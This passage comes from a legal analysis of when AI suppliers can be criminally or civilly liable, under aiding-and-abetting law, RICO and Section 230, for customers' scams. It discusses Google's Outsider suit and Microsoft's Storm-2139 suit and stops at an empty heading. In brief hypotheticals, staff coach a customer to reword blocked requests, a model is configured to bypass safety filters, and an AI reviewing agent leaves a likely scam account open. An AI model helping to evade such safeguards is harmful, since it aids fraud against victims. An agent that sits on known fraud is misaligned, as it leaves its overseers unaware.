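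*Cox*'s limit to two kinds of proof of intent shouldn't apply to criminal aiding and abetting. Courts created liability for other people's infringement, which the Copyright Act doesn't mention, and the majority didn't want to expand it. But Congress has expressly made it a crime to aid any federal offense, so a prosecutor can use any evidence of intent. Still, defense lawyers will surely cite the 163,148 notices in *Cox* to argue that the Court thinks warnings prove little.

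### What a supplier's records can prove

An AI supplier generates far more evidence about its customers than a sugar wholesaler did. Most of it helps prove knowledge, but only some helps prove intent.

Abuse reports prove that somebody told the supplier, and they carry more weight from the police than from a stranger. An internal account review is better evidence, because it records what an employee concluded. Notes such as "Probably a romance scam, send to enforcement" and "Probably a romance scam, but spends $40,000 a month, leave" both show knowledge, but the first also shows an effort to act on it and the second a reason for doing nothing. Even the second note might not prove an intent to help the scam. Sony lost its case against Cox despite pointing to messages in which Cox employees seemed to put subscribers' payments ahead of acting on copyright notices.

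An advertising claim can prove a supplier's intent if it would attract mainly criminals. "Never refuses a request" appeals to novelists and security researchers as well as scammers, so a court might decide that it doesn't prove intent, as with the pistols given Spanish-language names. "Passes your bank's face check" would attract few honest customers and "works on lonely widowers" would attract none, so those claims are stronger evidence of intent.

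Support chats are often the most revealing records because they show how a supplier treats a particular customer. Just Security compares the prosecutions of Backpage, a classified advertising site, and FedEx. Backpage's staff edited prostitution ads to remove explicit wording and coached advertisers on getting past its moderation. Two officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others. FedEx allegedly kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings from federal agencies, but it treated them like its other customers. Prosecutors dropped the FedEx case four days into the trial without explaining why, so no court ruled on whether those warnings were enough. An AI company's support agent who explains how to reword a blocked request for a fake bank alert would be doing much the same as Backpage's staff, if the agent understood what the message was for.

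Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen examples, often to suit one customer. If engineers do this by hand for a customer whose examples are transcripts of successful investment scams, they will find it very hard to deny that they knew about the fraud or meant to help. But many developers let customers upload examples and start the training themselves. When no employee looks at the files, the developer is providing an automated service on the same terms to everyone, which is much weaker evidence of knowledge or intent.

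### Flags that nobody read

Developers use classifiers, programs that score accounts or messages for signs of fraud. A classifier can flag an account months before any employee looks at it. The courts' tests for knowledge concern what a person believed, so the flag alone doesn't meet them. It is evidence that the company could have known, which is closer to negligence.

But people can know how accurate the flags are overall. If a classifier flags 1,000 accounts a week and reviewers find that 90% of a sample belong to scammers, the head of the safety team knows that about 900 of this week's flagged accounts are probably fraudulent. Under *Smith & Wesson*, knowing that some unidentified customers break the law is not enough. But the developer has a list, and anyone who knows the 90% figure has reason to believe that each account on it is probably a scammer's. That could satisfy the first half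 of the willful-blindness test, and an order to leave the list unopened could satisfy the second. A backlog caused by a shortage of reviewers probably couldn't, unless somebody had kept the team small to avoid finding out. If the reviewers confirmed only 2% of the flags, an unread flag would prove almost nothing.

A prosecutor may learn more from the settings around the classifier than from its flags. If an engineer programs the system to ignore flags on customers who spend more than $10,000 a month, a person has decided in advance how to handle flags on all of those customers. The rule also gives them special treatment, which the plaintiffs in *Taamneh* couldn't show.

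A company can know or intend something only through the people who work for it. Just Security cites *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), in which the Supreme Court held that a company can be guilty of crimes that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. The employee needn't be an executive, so if a salesperson knowingly helps a scammer avoid a ban in order to keep the account, the company could be liable too, even if its rules forbade this.

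Proving what a supplier knew or intended is harder when the knowledge is divided among employees. One employee may know that an account belongs to a scammer while another unknowingly renews its contract. Courts have disagreed about whether to combine what different employees knew. Even if they do, two innocent states of mind don't obviously amount to an intent to defraud.

Companies are also starting to hand reviews to AI agents. An agent might record that an account is "very likely a scam" and leave it open without any person seeing the note. A Just Security article predicts that companies will increasingly face criminal liability through their AI agents, and mentions *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. That case offers limited support here because the claim was for negligence, so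 the customer didn't have to prove that anyone knew the advice was wrong. A wire fraud prosecutor would have to persuade a court that an AI agent's findings count as the company's knowledge, which no case described here has decided.

### Whether knowledge should be enough

Recent legal writing mostly predicts that prosecutors will struggle to convict suppliers of general-purpose AI. Just Security expects prosecutors to need evidence of affirmative choices that help criminals, such as setting up a model to bypass its safety filters. It quotes an August 2025 speech by Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, who said that developers of "neutral tools" generally shouldn't be held responsible for other people's misuse if they had no criminal intent. Galeotti was talking about cryptocurrency software, but he also called the law technology-neutral. His speech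 doesn't bind later prosecutors.

Commentators on copyright see the same trend. Ochoa wrote in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the majority in *Cox* seemingly rejected a standard based on knowledge and material contribution that appeals courts had used for over 50 years. In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder to sue AI companies over infringing material their users generate.

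The best argument for a broader rule comes from Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but for a different reason. She argued that a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge alone, when someone goes ahead knowing that harm is substantially certain. For example, a person who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot somebody, could be liable without wanting anyone to be shot. In her view, Cox was not liable because the notices identified only an internet connection, and the infringer could have been anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password.

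An AI developer often has much less of that excuse, because its records tie each prompt to an account. It may not know the customer's real name, but it knows which customer is committing the fraud, whereas Cox knew only which building the infringement came from. If courts adopted Sotomayor's approach in criminal cases, a developer that kept serving a confirmed scammer would face a real risk of criminal liability. So far only two justices have endorsed that approach, and in *Smith & Wesson* all nine joined an opinion doubting that knowingly supplying a lawbreaker could ever be enough by itself.

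Some officials and judges are more open to holding AI companies liable. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, describes a criminal investigation of OpenAI by Florida's attorney general and a state lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He also discusses *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot. A federal judge in Florida let several claims proceed, including one that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies' wrongdoing. Rinkerman leaves open whether Florida is leading a trend or is an outlier.

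In *Garcia*, the judge ruled on whether the allegations were sufficient, not whether they were true, and the case concerned physical harm rather than fraud. The judge's conclusion that the defendants owed a duty of care may be the part most relevant to fraud. In *Smith & Wesson*, the Court said that failing to act rarely counts as aiding a crime unless there is an independent duty to act. A duty in a negligence suit may not qualify as such a duty in a criminal case. But if a legislature required AI suppliers to close accounts they knew were fraudulent, a supplier could no longer defend itself just by saying it had done nothing.

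### What the four suppliers knew and wanted

The Telegram seller knows what its customers do and wants more such customers, so it resembles the drug company in *Direct Sales*. It could argue that film-makers also use face-swap software. That argument might work for the software alone, but it is much weaker for a package that includes scam chat scripts and that the seller advertises to scammers. The seller doesn't need to have met its customers. A court might accept that it aided fraud as a category, because it offered every subscriber the same criminal help. Prosecutors would still have to prove that some subscribers used the package to commit fraud.

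Little suggests that the reseller wants its buyers' scams to succeed. It offers its low prices to everyone, not as a discount on a known criminal's bulk orders. A single conversation could change this if a buyer says that a developer has banned him for phishing and the reseller recommends a stolen key that "never gets checked". The reseller would then have learned of the crime and adapted its service to help.

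The host is the closest case. Its 40 abuse reports all concern one customer, whereas Mexico couldn't name the dealers it complained about. If an employee read even a few detailed reports, the host probably knew about the fraud. Even so, under current law it probably isn't guilty of aiding the fraud if it only kept renting out the same machines on the same terms. Sotomayor's approach could produce the opposite result, since the host would be almost certain that its next month of service would help defraud somebody. Prosecutors would look for anything beyond ordinary service, such as a discount that a manager offered the customer after the complaints arrived.

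For the developer, the date a person confirmed the flag matters more than the date it was raised. If someone confirmed it on day 28 and the account closed on day 30, there is little to prosecute. If someone confirmed it on day 2, the developer knowingly served a scammer for four weeks and had plenty of time to stop. That establishes knowledge but not a wish for the scam to succeed, and the delay may have an innocent explanation. Investigators sometimes leave an account open to find others linked to it or to help the police. The developer could prove this much more easily if someone had recorded the reason at the time.

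## Racketeering suits brought by Google and Microsoft over misuse of AI

Google and Microsoft have sued people who used their models for wrongdoing or resold access to them. Neither company is asking the court in these suits to hold a model's developer responsible for a customer's fraud. The suits are still relevant to suppliers because some of the defendants are suppliers themselves. One group allegedly rented out a scam kit by the week, and another resold stolen access to Microsoft's AI service.

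### Google's suit against the Outsider Enterprise

Google filed its suit in federal court in Manhattan on June 12, 2026, against 25 people whose real names it doesn't know. It calls them the Outsider Enterprise, after the phishing kit they allegedly make and sell. Swift (2026), in *Google brings first US suit over abuse of its AI products*, reports that the suit is Google's first over misuse of Gemini.

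Customers rented the kit through an automated Telegram account for $88 a week or $200 a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *FBI dismantles Chinese phishing service that coached buyers to generate scam sites*. They chose from more than 290 templates imitating banks, phone companies, government agencies and road-toll systems. The software relayed victims' entries in real time and could ask victims for the one-time codes that protect their accounts.

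Google alleges that several groups divide the work, according to eWeek's *Google Lawsuit*. One builds and maintains the templates. Another supplies lists of targets compiled from public records, social media and data breaches. A third provides the phones, SIM cards and modems for sending texts in bulk, and a fourth turns the stolen data into money and launders it.

This division of labor helps Google's case, because specialists who supply one another with targets and tools clearly have the relationships that *Boyle* requires. Yona adds that customers share techniques and coordinate campaigns in Outsider's Telegram channels, which gives Google an argument for including them too. It would still be hard to include someone who rented the kit for a week and never spoke to anybody.

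Gemini had a fairly small part in the alleged scheme. Google says Outsider gave customers step-by-step instructions, including a video, for using Gemini to code a web page, which they then loaded into the kit and turned into a scam site. This gave them more variety than the templates alone, but the kit worked without Gemini. Google's racketeering claims don't depend on Gemini either, since Google had brought similar ones in November 2025 against the makers of Lighthouse, another phishing kit from China. *Google Joins the Fight Against Fraud*, a summary by the law firm Baird Holm, gives Gemini a role in both suits, but that seems to be a mix-up, because Google describes Outsider as its first case of this kind.

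The instructions hurt Outsider's legal position more than its choice of AI model does. In *Smith & Wesson*, the Supreme Court looked for steps that a seller had taken to promote a crime, and a tutorial on making fake websites is clearly such a step. Google, by contrast, offered Gemini to everyone and didn't encourage anybody to use it for phishing. The suit shows that Google knew about this misuse by June 2026 at the latest. But Google says it responded by adding safeguards and detection systems, which would make it hard to argue that it wanted the scams to succeed.

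Google brought two racketeering claims, one for conducting the enterprise through repeated wire fraud and one for conspiracy. Its other claims are for trademark infringement, unfair competition and false advertising. Google wants damages and court orders that would shut the operation down.

The FBI acted at the same time, in Operation Ghost Hook. CyberScoop's *FBI takes down massive China-based cybercrime network that caused $1.9B in losses* reports that officials seized the domains of Outsider's main administrative servers, an online storefront and thousands of phishing domains. They took roughly $100,000 from the group's payment wallets, equal to about 500 monthly subscriptions. The FBI also used one of Outsider's own Telegram bots to gather information about its customers. That information may be more valuable than the money, because it could help prosecutors connect the kit to particular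 frauds.

Estimates of the damage vary widely. Google's *How we're combatting AI scams with security, legislation and more* refers to hundreds of thousands of victims and losses "estimated in the millions". The FBI estimates losses of $1.9 billion since July 2023 and links Outsider's domains to nearly 3.9 million stolen credit cards, which works out to about $490 a card. Federal sentencing guidelines assume a loss of at least $500 for each stolen card, even if nobody used it, so the FBI may have multiplied the number of cards by a standard amount instead of adding up actual losses.

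Google also detected 1.59 million web addresses linked to Outsider in the five months to mid-April 2026. One site can have many addresses, and Google counts 9,000 fake websites, though some news reports call the 1.59 million addresses fake websites.

The court first issued a temporary restraining order against Outsider's operations worldwide, according to ChatAI's *Google Sues Chinese Phishing Group for Using Gemini AI* (2026), an AI-written summary of another outlet's reporting. Law360's *Google Gets Judge To Block 'Outsider Enterprise' Phishing* reports that on June 26 a judge barred the group from having its members use Gemini and other AI tools for text-message scams. That appears to have been the latest ruling as of early December 2026. Google concedes that China is unlikely to extradite the defendants, so the suit will probably end in a default judgment, which a court can enter when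 a defendant doesn't respond.

### Microsoft's suit over resold access to its AI service

Microsoft's case concerns Storm-2139, the network that resold stolen access to the Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in the Eastern District of Virginia in December 2024. In February 2025, Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) named four of the alleged toolmakers and resellers: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam.

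The alleged victims of the fraud are Microsoft and its customers. Microsoft says that the defendants stole customers' API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to the service, and used up credit that those customers had paid for. Its racketeering claim is about the stolen service and would be much the same if the defendants had generated harmless images, although Microsoft has focused in public on the sexual images that resulted.

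Microsoft's RICO claim relies on wire fraud and access-device fraud as the predicate offenses. Microsoft sues separately under section 1030, the federal hacking law, because most hacking offenses don't count towards a RICO pattern. No judge in the case appears to have decided whether an API key counts as an access device.

Microsoft treats the toolmakers, the resellers and four of their customers as one "Azure Abuse Enterprise". It leaves three other customers off its list of members because they don't seem to have made any prohibited images. This distinction is strange, because all seven customers allegedly used stolen access, which is the fraud Microsoft complains of.

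Including any customers as defendants is ambitious under the operation-or-management test, because someone who buys access and types requests directs very little. Microsoft alleges that the four customers contributed "resources, devices, and prompt engineering", which sounds like using the product. A claim under RICO's conspiracy provision, like the one Google brought against Outsider, would have avoided this problem in most courts. Microsoft alleges that the defendants conspired, but its RICO claim is only under section 1962(c).

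The scheme's short duration is another difficulty. Microsoft says that the enterprise operated from at least July to September 2024, and most of the dates it gives fall between July 26 and September 17, less than eight weeks apart. One sentence extends the fraud to "at least January 2025 DATE", where "DATE" appears to be a leftover placeholder. Under *H. J. Inc.*, even six months would probably be too short for crimes that have stopped, so Microsoft has to show a threat that they would continue.

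Microsoft has a good argument that the crimes threatened to continue. It says that the defendants stopped only because it canceled the stolen keys, and that they would probably start again if they got new ones. Yuen had also allegedly built a version of the tool for Google's cloud service, using what seem to be stolen Google credentials. Selling stolen access is unlawful from the first sale, so crime was this network's regular way of doing business. The scheme may also have lasted longer than eight weeks, since Microsoft discovered the misuse in late July 2024 and its dates begin roughly when it started watching.

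The same dates could help a developer accused of acting too slowly. Microsoft knew about the stolen keys in late July, yet the fraudulent access went on until at least the middle of September. Microsoft was presumably working out which accounts the thieves had taken over and how their network operated, and nobody would seriously suggest that it was helping them. Microsoft also explains that its reviewers can read a customer's prompts only after its monitoring system flags them, and that it usually lets the customer explain or fix the problem before suspending access. If the key was stolen, Microsoft's warning would go to the honest account holder. A developer that took a month to close a scammer's account could point to similar steps, if it had taken them.

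Microsoft won a restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which allowed it to seize a website the network depended on. According to Microsoft, suspected members then emailed its lawyers to blame one another, and some posted the lawyers' personal details online. Microsoft dropped its claims against a defendant in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible prosecution, and said it was preparing to refer the case to law enforcement in the United States and abroad. The court does not seem to have issued a final judgment or ruled on whether the network violated RICO.

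### How orders work against unnamed defendants abroad

An unidentified scammer in China can ignore an American judge, but the companies that keep the scammer's websites online often can't. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order before the defendants know about the suit. The order normally lasts two weeks, and a preliminary injunction can then replace it until the case ends. The plaintiff takes these orders to the companies that register the defendants' domain names or host their websites, and those companies take the sites offline.

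Many of those companies are American. Storm-2139 used one .org and one .net web address, and Microsoft pointed out that the organizations managing both endings are in Reston, Virginia. The court could therefore disrupt the network without reaching anyone in Iran or Vietnam.

In the Lighthouse case, Google said that the restraining order effectively shut the service down within hours, according to The Next Web's *Google sues suspected Chinese cybercrime ring that used Gemini*. At a later hearing, Google's lawyer told the judge that two servers and 2,100 of about 2,500 domains were down (Inner City Press, 2025). These are Google's own figures, and they don't measure how much fraud stopped.

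Lighthouse also shows why Google uses RICO when it already has trademark law. The kit had more than 600 templates imitating over 400 organizations, and Google's logos appeared on at least a quarter of them, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Trademark law protects Google against pages that misuse its brand, while a racketeering claim covers the whole operation, including pages that imitate a bank or the postal service.

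Google has used the same method in a case that didn't involve AI. In 2025 it sued 25 unnamed defendants over BadBox 2.0, a botnet (a network of infected devices that criminals control remotely). The *Preliminary Injunction Order* from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York puts the botnet's size at over ten million devices and lists claims under RICO and the federal hacking law. An injunction can help cut the devices off from the servers that control them, but it can't remove the malware.

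A court still has to make sure the defendants have a chance to learn about the suit, which is difficult when nobody knows who they are. In another case, Microsoft posted an online notice warning five unnamed defendants that the court might rule against them if they didn't respond. *'Baby Shark' Ruling Doesn't Stop Google Anti-Phishing Fight* (Brush, 2026) reports that a Manhattan judge accepted electronic notice in a Google suit against an alleged phishing group in China, even though an appeals court had insisted on mail in a case about "Baby Shark" products. If the judge had also insisted on mail, Google would have needed a postal address for people it knew only from the internet.

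These orders also change a host's legal position. The invented host with 40 abuse reports can argue that it only kept providing an ordinary service. But if Google then delivers an injunction that lists the customer's domains, and the host knowingly helps the customer evade it, a judge could hold the host in contempt. Google wouldn't need to prove that the host had joined a racketeering enterprise.

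### What an uncontested ruling is worth

Google and Microsoft have won most of these orders unopposed. At the Lighthouse hearing, Google's lawyer told the judge that nobody had a legitimate interest in letting the phishing continue, and the judge granted the injunction. That was surely the right result, but it did little to test Google's theory of the enterprise.

To grant a preliminary injunction, a judge generally has to find that the plaintiff is likely to win, but a likely win on one claim can be enough. If Google has a strong trademark claim, for instance, the judge doesn't need to rely on RICO to issue an order against a phishing group.

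A default judgment goes further because it ends the case, but the court accepts the plaintiff's factual allegations as true. Gamereactor's *A Permanent Injunction Follows Nintendo's $4.5 Million Judgment* (2026) describes a typical example, in which a man accused of running online shops for pirated games never answered Nintendo's suit. The judge considered whether the amount was reasonable, but nobody tested the accusations at trial. In a RICO case, the judge should still ask whether the alleged facts, if true, would violate the statute. But the judge may not look closely at a weak element, such as a customer's role in directing the enterprise, if no opposing lawyer is there to point it out.

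A default judgment can also be undone if the defendant later appears. *Spam-Filtered Email Service Unwinds a $13M Default Judgment* (Goldman, 2026) describes a trademark case in which this happened because a spam filter had caught the emailed court papers. A reseller with a registered company and some honest customers is more likely to come forward with such an argument than a phishing gang is.

A trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, so a later judge would follow it only if its reasoning was persuasive. A plaintiff suing the invented Telegram seller could reasonably cite Outsider and Lighthouse, since the judges in both cases granted orders against scam-kit makers whom Google had accused of racketeering. The rulings would be almost useless against the developer of a general-purpose model, because in these cases the developer was the plaintiff.

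Google's suit over the Glupteba botnet came closest to being fully contested. Google (2021) brought racketeering and other claims against named Russian defendants, saying the botnet had damaged its reputation and its relationships with users and forced it to spend heavily on fighting back. Two of the defendants hired an American lawyer and disputed the case. But in 2022 the judge entered a default judgment against them to punish them for misleading the court, so the racketeering claim never went to trial.

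## Whether fraud victims can sue an AI supplier under RICO

Section 1964(c) of Title 18, which Google and Microsoft used to sue over harm to their own businesses, lets anyone sue if a RICO violation injures their business or property. Suppose a retired teacher in Ohio lost $80,000 to an investment scam in which a chatbot wrote every message. The scammers are abroad and she will probably never learn their names, so she sues the company that supplied the AI. She has to show only that her account is more likely true than not, whereas a prosecutor would need proof beyond a reasonable doubt. If she won, the court would triple her damages to $240,000. But she faces several obstacles that a prosecutor doesn't.

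### Losing money counts as an injury

Loss is the easy part of a RICO claim for fraud victims to prove. In *Medical Marijuana, Inc. v. Horn* (2025), a truck driver with back and shoulder pain took a hemp product that its maker had advertised as free of THC, the mind-altering chemical in marijuana. He failed a drug test, lost his job and sued under RICO. The maker argued that RICO didn't cover his loss because it came from a personal injury, swallowing THC. The Supreme Court ruled for the driver by five votes to four. It held that a plaintiff can recover for lost business or property even if a personal injury led to the loss, though not for the personal injury itself.

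The teacher can therefore claim her $80,000 but nothing for her distress. The Court left "property" undefined and warned that it might not include "every penny in the plaintiff's pocketbook", so a claim for the cost of therapy would be doubtful. Stolen savings are a much clearer case, since even the hemp company conceded that draining someone's bank account injures their property.

### Whether the scammer's own act breaks the link

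The RICO violation must also have directly caused the victim's loss. The Supreme Court reviewed its main cases on this requirement in *Hemi Group, LLC v. City of New York* (2010). In *Holmes* (1992), people allegedly manipulated stock prices. When the prices collapsed, two brokers failed, and an organization that protects brokers' customers had to pay nearly $13 million. It couldn't recover the money under RICO because the fraud had directly harmed only the brokers. In *Anza* (2006), a steel company allegedly cheated New York State out of sales tax, which let it undercut a rival's prices. The rival lost its claim because the state was the direct victim.

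*Hemi* concerned an online cigarette seller that hadn't sent New York State the customer reports that federal law required. Without them, New York City couldn't track down buyers who owed it tax. The Court rejected the city's claim because the buyers, not Hemi, had failed to pay the tax. It refused to extend RICO to a defendant whose fraud on one party merely "made it easier" for someone else to harm the plaintiff.

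*Bridge v. Phoenix Bond & Indemnity Co.* is more helpful to victims. Some bidders at a county's auctions of tax liens had allegedly lied to the county to get more than their share, and rival bidders sued. The Supreme Court (2008) held that the rivals could sue without having relied on the lies. The lies had injured only them, and nothing else explained their loss.

An AI supplier would cite *Hemi* and argue that it only made things easier for the scammer. The strength of that defense depends on which crime the teacher relies on, since courts look for a direct link between the predicate offense and the injury. If the offense is the scammers' wire fraud, the link is direct, because they lied to her and she paid. A supplier that had joined their conspiracy would be answerable for that fraud. In *Beck v. Prupis* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a RICO conspiracy plaintiff must have been injured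 by an act of racketeering or something else that RICO forbids, and the scam messages would qualify. The scammers' free choice to defraud her doesn't break the link here. The main difficulty is proving that the supplier conspired with them.

The defense is much stronger if the predicate offense is the supplier's own, such as selling stolen keys to AI accounts. The account owners are the direct victims of that crime. Other people then chose to use the access to defraud the teacher, so her position is much like New York City's in *Hemi*. It wouldn't help her to argue that anyone selling stolen access should have expected fraud, because the Court wrote in *Horn* that "foreseeability does not cut it".

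The victim also needs evidence that the supplier served the scammers who defrauded her. A chat transcript rarely shows which model wrote it. The supplier's billing records might show that the scammers were customers, but she can normally demand those records only after her complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

### When the scam involves securities

In 1995, Congress amended section 1964(c) to bar RICO suits over securities fraud, which means fraud in buying or selling investments such as company shares. A plaintiff can't avoid the bar by calling the conduct wire fraud, because the bar depends on what the defendant did. It doesn't protect a defendant who has been criminally convicted in connection with the fraud. So if one of the scammers is convicted, the victim can sue him, but an unconvicted supplier can still invoke the bar.

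Whether the restriction applies therefore depends largely on what she thought she was buying. Company shares are securities, and a stake in a pooled fund whose manager promises to earn the profits usually is too, even if the fund never existed. If she thought she was buying bitcoin for herself on an exchange that turned out to be fake, the restriction might not apply, since regulators have generally treated bitcoin as a commodity. The restriction mostly doesn't cover romance scams and fake toll notices. But investment fraud made up about 70% of the AI-related losses in the FBI's 2025 figures, so the restriction could block some of the largest claims.

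The restriction can also protect a defendant whom the victim couldn't have sued under securities law. In *MLSMK Investment Co. v. JP Morgan Chase & Co.* (2011), an investor who had lost money to Bernard Madoff accused Madoff's bank of conspiring with him. The Second Circuit held that the restriction barred the RICO claim, even though securities law doesn't let investors sue those who merely aided a fraud.

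A suit over scam ads allegedly written with AI has already failed under a similar federal law. In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, investors had seen Facebook and Instagram ads for investment groups, joined the groups on WhatsApp and bought shares in a Chinese company that became nearly worthless. They sued Meta under state law, alleging that its generative-AI advertising tools had helped write the ads. In June 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg dismissed the case under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which blocks many state-law class actions over securities fraud. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes his reasoning that the act applied if Meta's false statements had mattered to the purchase of the shares, and that the claims failed anyway if they hadn't. Another judge followed this ruling in two related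 cases in July.

Suing under RICO instead wouldn't have helped these investors, because section 1964(c) has its own restriction. They could in theory sue Meta for securities fraud. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* treats that as a real danger for platforms whose tools generate investment ads, but Goldman expects such claims to be very hard to plead.

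### No civil liability for aiding a racketeer

In a criminal case, someone who deliberately helps a fraud is as guilty as the person who commits it. That rule doesn't carry over to private suits. In *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), a securities case, the Supreme Court held that a right to sue people who violate a statute doesn't include a right to sue those who aided them, unless Congress provided one. The Third Circuit applied this to RICO in *Rolo v. City Investing Co. Liquidating Trust* (1998), holding that victims can't sue someone for only aiding a violation, and other courts have generally agreed. Congress did allow victims to sue people who aid certain acts of terrorism, and the plaintiffs in *Taamneh* sued under that provision.

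The teacher must therefore show that the supplier itself violated section 1962. The operation-or-management test from *Reves* rules out nearly every supplier under section 1962(c), so she is left with conspiracy. Her best precedent is *Smith v. Berg*. The same appeals court that rejected aiding-and-abetting claims under RICO let defrauded home buyers in that case sue companies for knowingly agreeing to facilitate the scheme. Conspiracy differs from aiding and abetting because it requires an agreement, and an AI company that sells standard subscriptions can usually deny making one.

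State law may offer a fraud victim an easier claim. California, for example, lets victims sue anyone who knew of a fraud and gave it substantial help, even if there was no agreement. Judge Seeborg allowed a claim of this kind to go forward in March 2026, before he dismissed *Bouck*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026) reproduces much of that opinion. One ad showed a well-known Bank of America strategist apparently offering free stock tips on WhatsApp, with potential daily returns several times what shares normally earn in a year. The judge thought a jury could infer Meta's knowledge from its approval of such an ad after review. Meta replied that the review was largely automated, which he called "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use software for the job.

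The judge also suggested that Meta might have learned of the fraud earlier, when a scammer asked its AI tool for such an ad. If other courts accepted that, an AI developer could arguably be treated as knowing about every obviously fraudulent prompt its servers process. This would be a major change, because courts usually focus on what a company's employees believed. Goldman criticizes the judge for not properly considering when a machine's knowledge counts as its owner's, and this part of the ruling does seem thinly reasoned. The judge was ruling on the pleadings under California law, and the case ended before anyone had to prove what Meta knew.

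### Scams that cross borders

A private RICO plaintiff must have suffered an injury in the United States. The Supreme Court set this rule in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community* (2016), a suit by the European Community and 26 of its member states over an alleged scheme to launder drug money through cigarette sales. RICO's criminal provisions can apply abroad when the predicate offenses do, but the Court found no clear sign that Congress meant to allow private suits over foreign injuries.

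In *Yegiazaryan v. Smagin* (2023), the Supreme Court said that judges deciding where a RICO injury happened should consider the nature of the injury, the racketeering that directly caused it, and that racketeering's aims and effects. Smagin, who lived in Russia, had a $92 million California judgment against a man living in Beverly Hills. He alleged that the man had used shell companies and false claims to hide assets and avoid paying. The Court let Smagin sue, rejecting the defendants' argument that an economic injury always occurs where the victim lives.

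The teacher satisfies this test even if everyone who deceived her was in Cambodia, because they targeted someone in Ohio and took money from her American bank account. A British victim of the same group would probably fail it, because the scammers targeted her in Britain and the loss occurred there, although she could point out that an American company's computers had written the messages. She would have a better argument if the scammers had persuaded her to move her savings into a New York account and then emptied it.

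### Whether Section 230 covers what a model writes

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects websites and other online services from liability for what their users post. A court can't treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information from "another information content provider", meaning anyone else responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it.

Section 230 doesn't restrict the enforcement of federal criminal law, so it is no defense to a RICO prosecution. The teacher might argue that her suit falls within this exception too, because she has to prove a violation of a criminal statute. Courts have rejected that argument in similar cases. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and their relatives sued Facebook under a federal law that lets terrorism victims claim damages. The Second Circuit held that the exception covers only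 prosecutions, since that is what enforcing a criminal statute normally means and the exception's heading mentions only criminal law. The First Circuit had already reached the same result in a suit by sex-trafficking victims against Backpage. In 2018 Congress added a separate exception for certain civil trafficking claims, which it wouldn't have needed if the criminal exception already covered them. Section 230 has no equivalent exception for civil fraud claims.

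The teacher also cannot avoid Section 230 by suing under state law, because Congress barred any state-law liability inconsistent with it. The bar applies to state prosecutions as well as private suits.

So she needs to show that the words that deceived her didn't come wholly from "another". Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, of the law firm Katten, argue for protecting the supplier because a model's output depends on what the user asks for, and the model works the same way whether or not the user's purpose is lawful. Courts have protected other "neutral" tools for that reason, even when the company knew some users were breaking the law.

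Judge Seeborg took the opposite view in his March ruling in *Bouck*. He described an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who asked Meta's tool for an ad about making 10% weekly returns. The tool wrote the ad and added lines of its own, such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" He reasoned that scammers may have inspired such wording but Meta had created it, so Section 230 didn't protect Meta at that stage. On the same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms*, a similar case in which the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread scam ads, not that its AI had written them.

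Other evidence on whether Section 230 protects AI suppliers is mixed. GZERO Media quotes Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch's remark at a 2023 hearing that AI "generates poetry" and polemics, which goes beyond "picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content". Section 230's definitions cover software that does those four things, so the remark suggests that generative AI may fall outside them, though it was not a ruling. Collin Walke, a lawyer quoted by Fortune (2025), expected courts to extend the protection as far as they could. Senator Josh Hawley had proposed a bill to deny AI companies that protection, but Senator Ted Cruz objected and blocked it. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, contrasts *Bouck* with *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a court held that a website keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate content. The two rulings are compatible, since removing a user's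 post is different from writing one.

The argument that a model only rearranges other people's words, which supporters of protection sometimes make, seems weak. A Daily Journal article answers it with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also build their sentences from words and patterns they have encountered, and they are still liable for what they say. Suppliers have a better argument, which is that courts normally ask whether a company contributed to what made the content unlawful. Meta's tool allegedly wrote false promises of investment returns, so the illegality was in the text. But a polite reminder about an unpaid toll is harmless until a scammer sends it to someone who owes nothing, so the fraud comes from the scammer even though a model wrote every word. The teacher's case is somewhere in between, and is stronger if the model invented the fund's past returns than if it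 translated figures the scammer had typed in.

Even a defendant with a good Section 230 argument may now have to spend longer in court. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that the section is a defense to liability, not an immunity from being sued. Masnick (2026) criticizes the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, on the technology site Techdirt, because he thinks the section's main value was in ending bad cases early. A longer case would give the teacher a better chance of seeing the supplier's records.

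### RICO suits by victims so far

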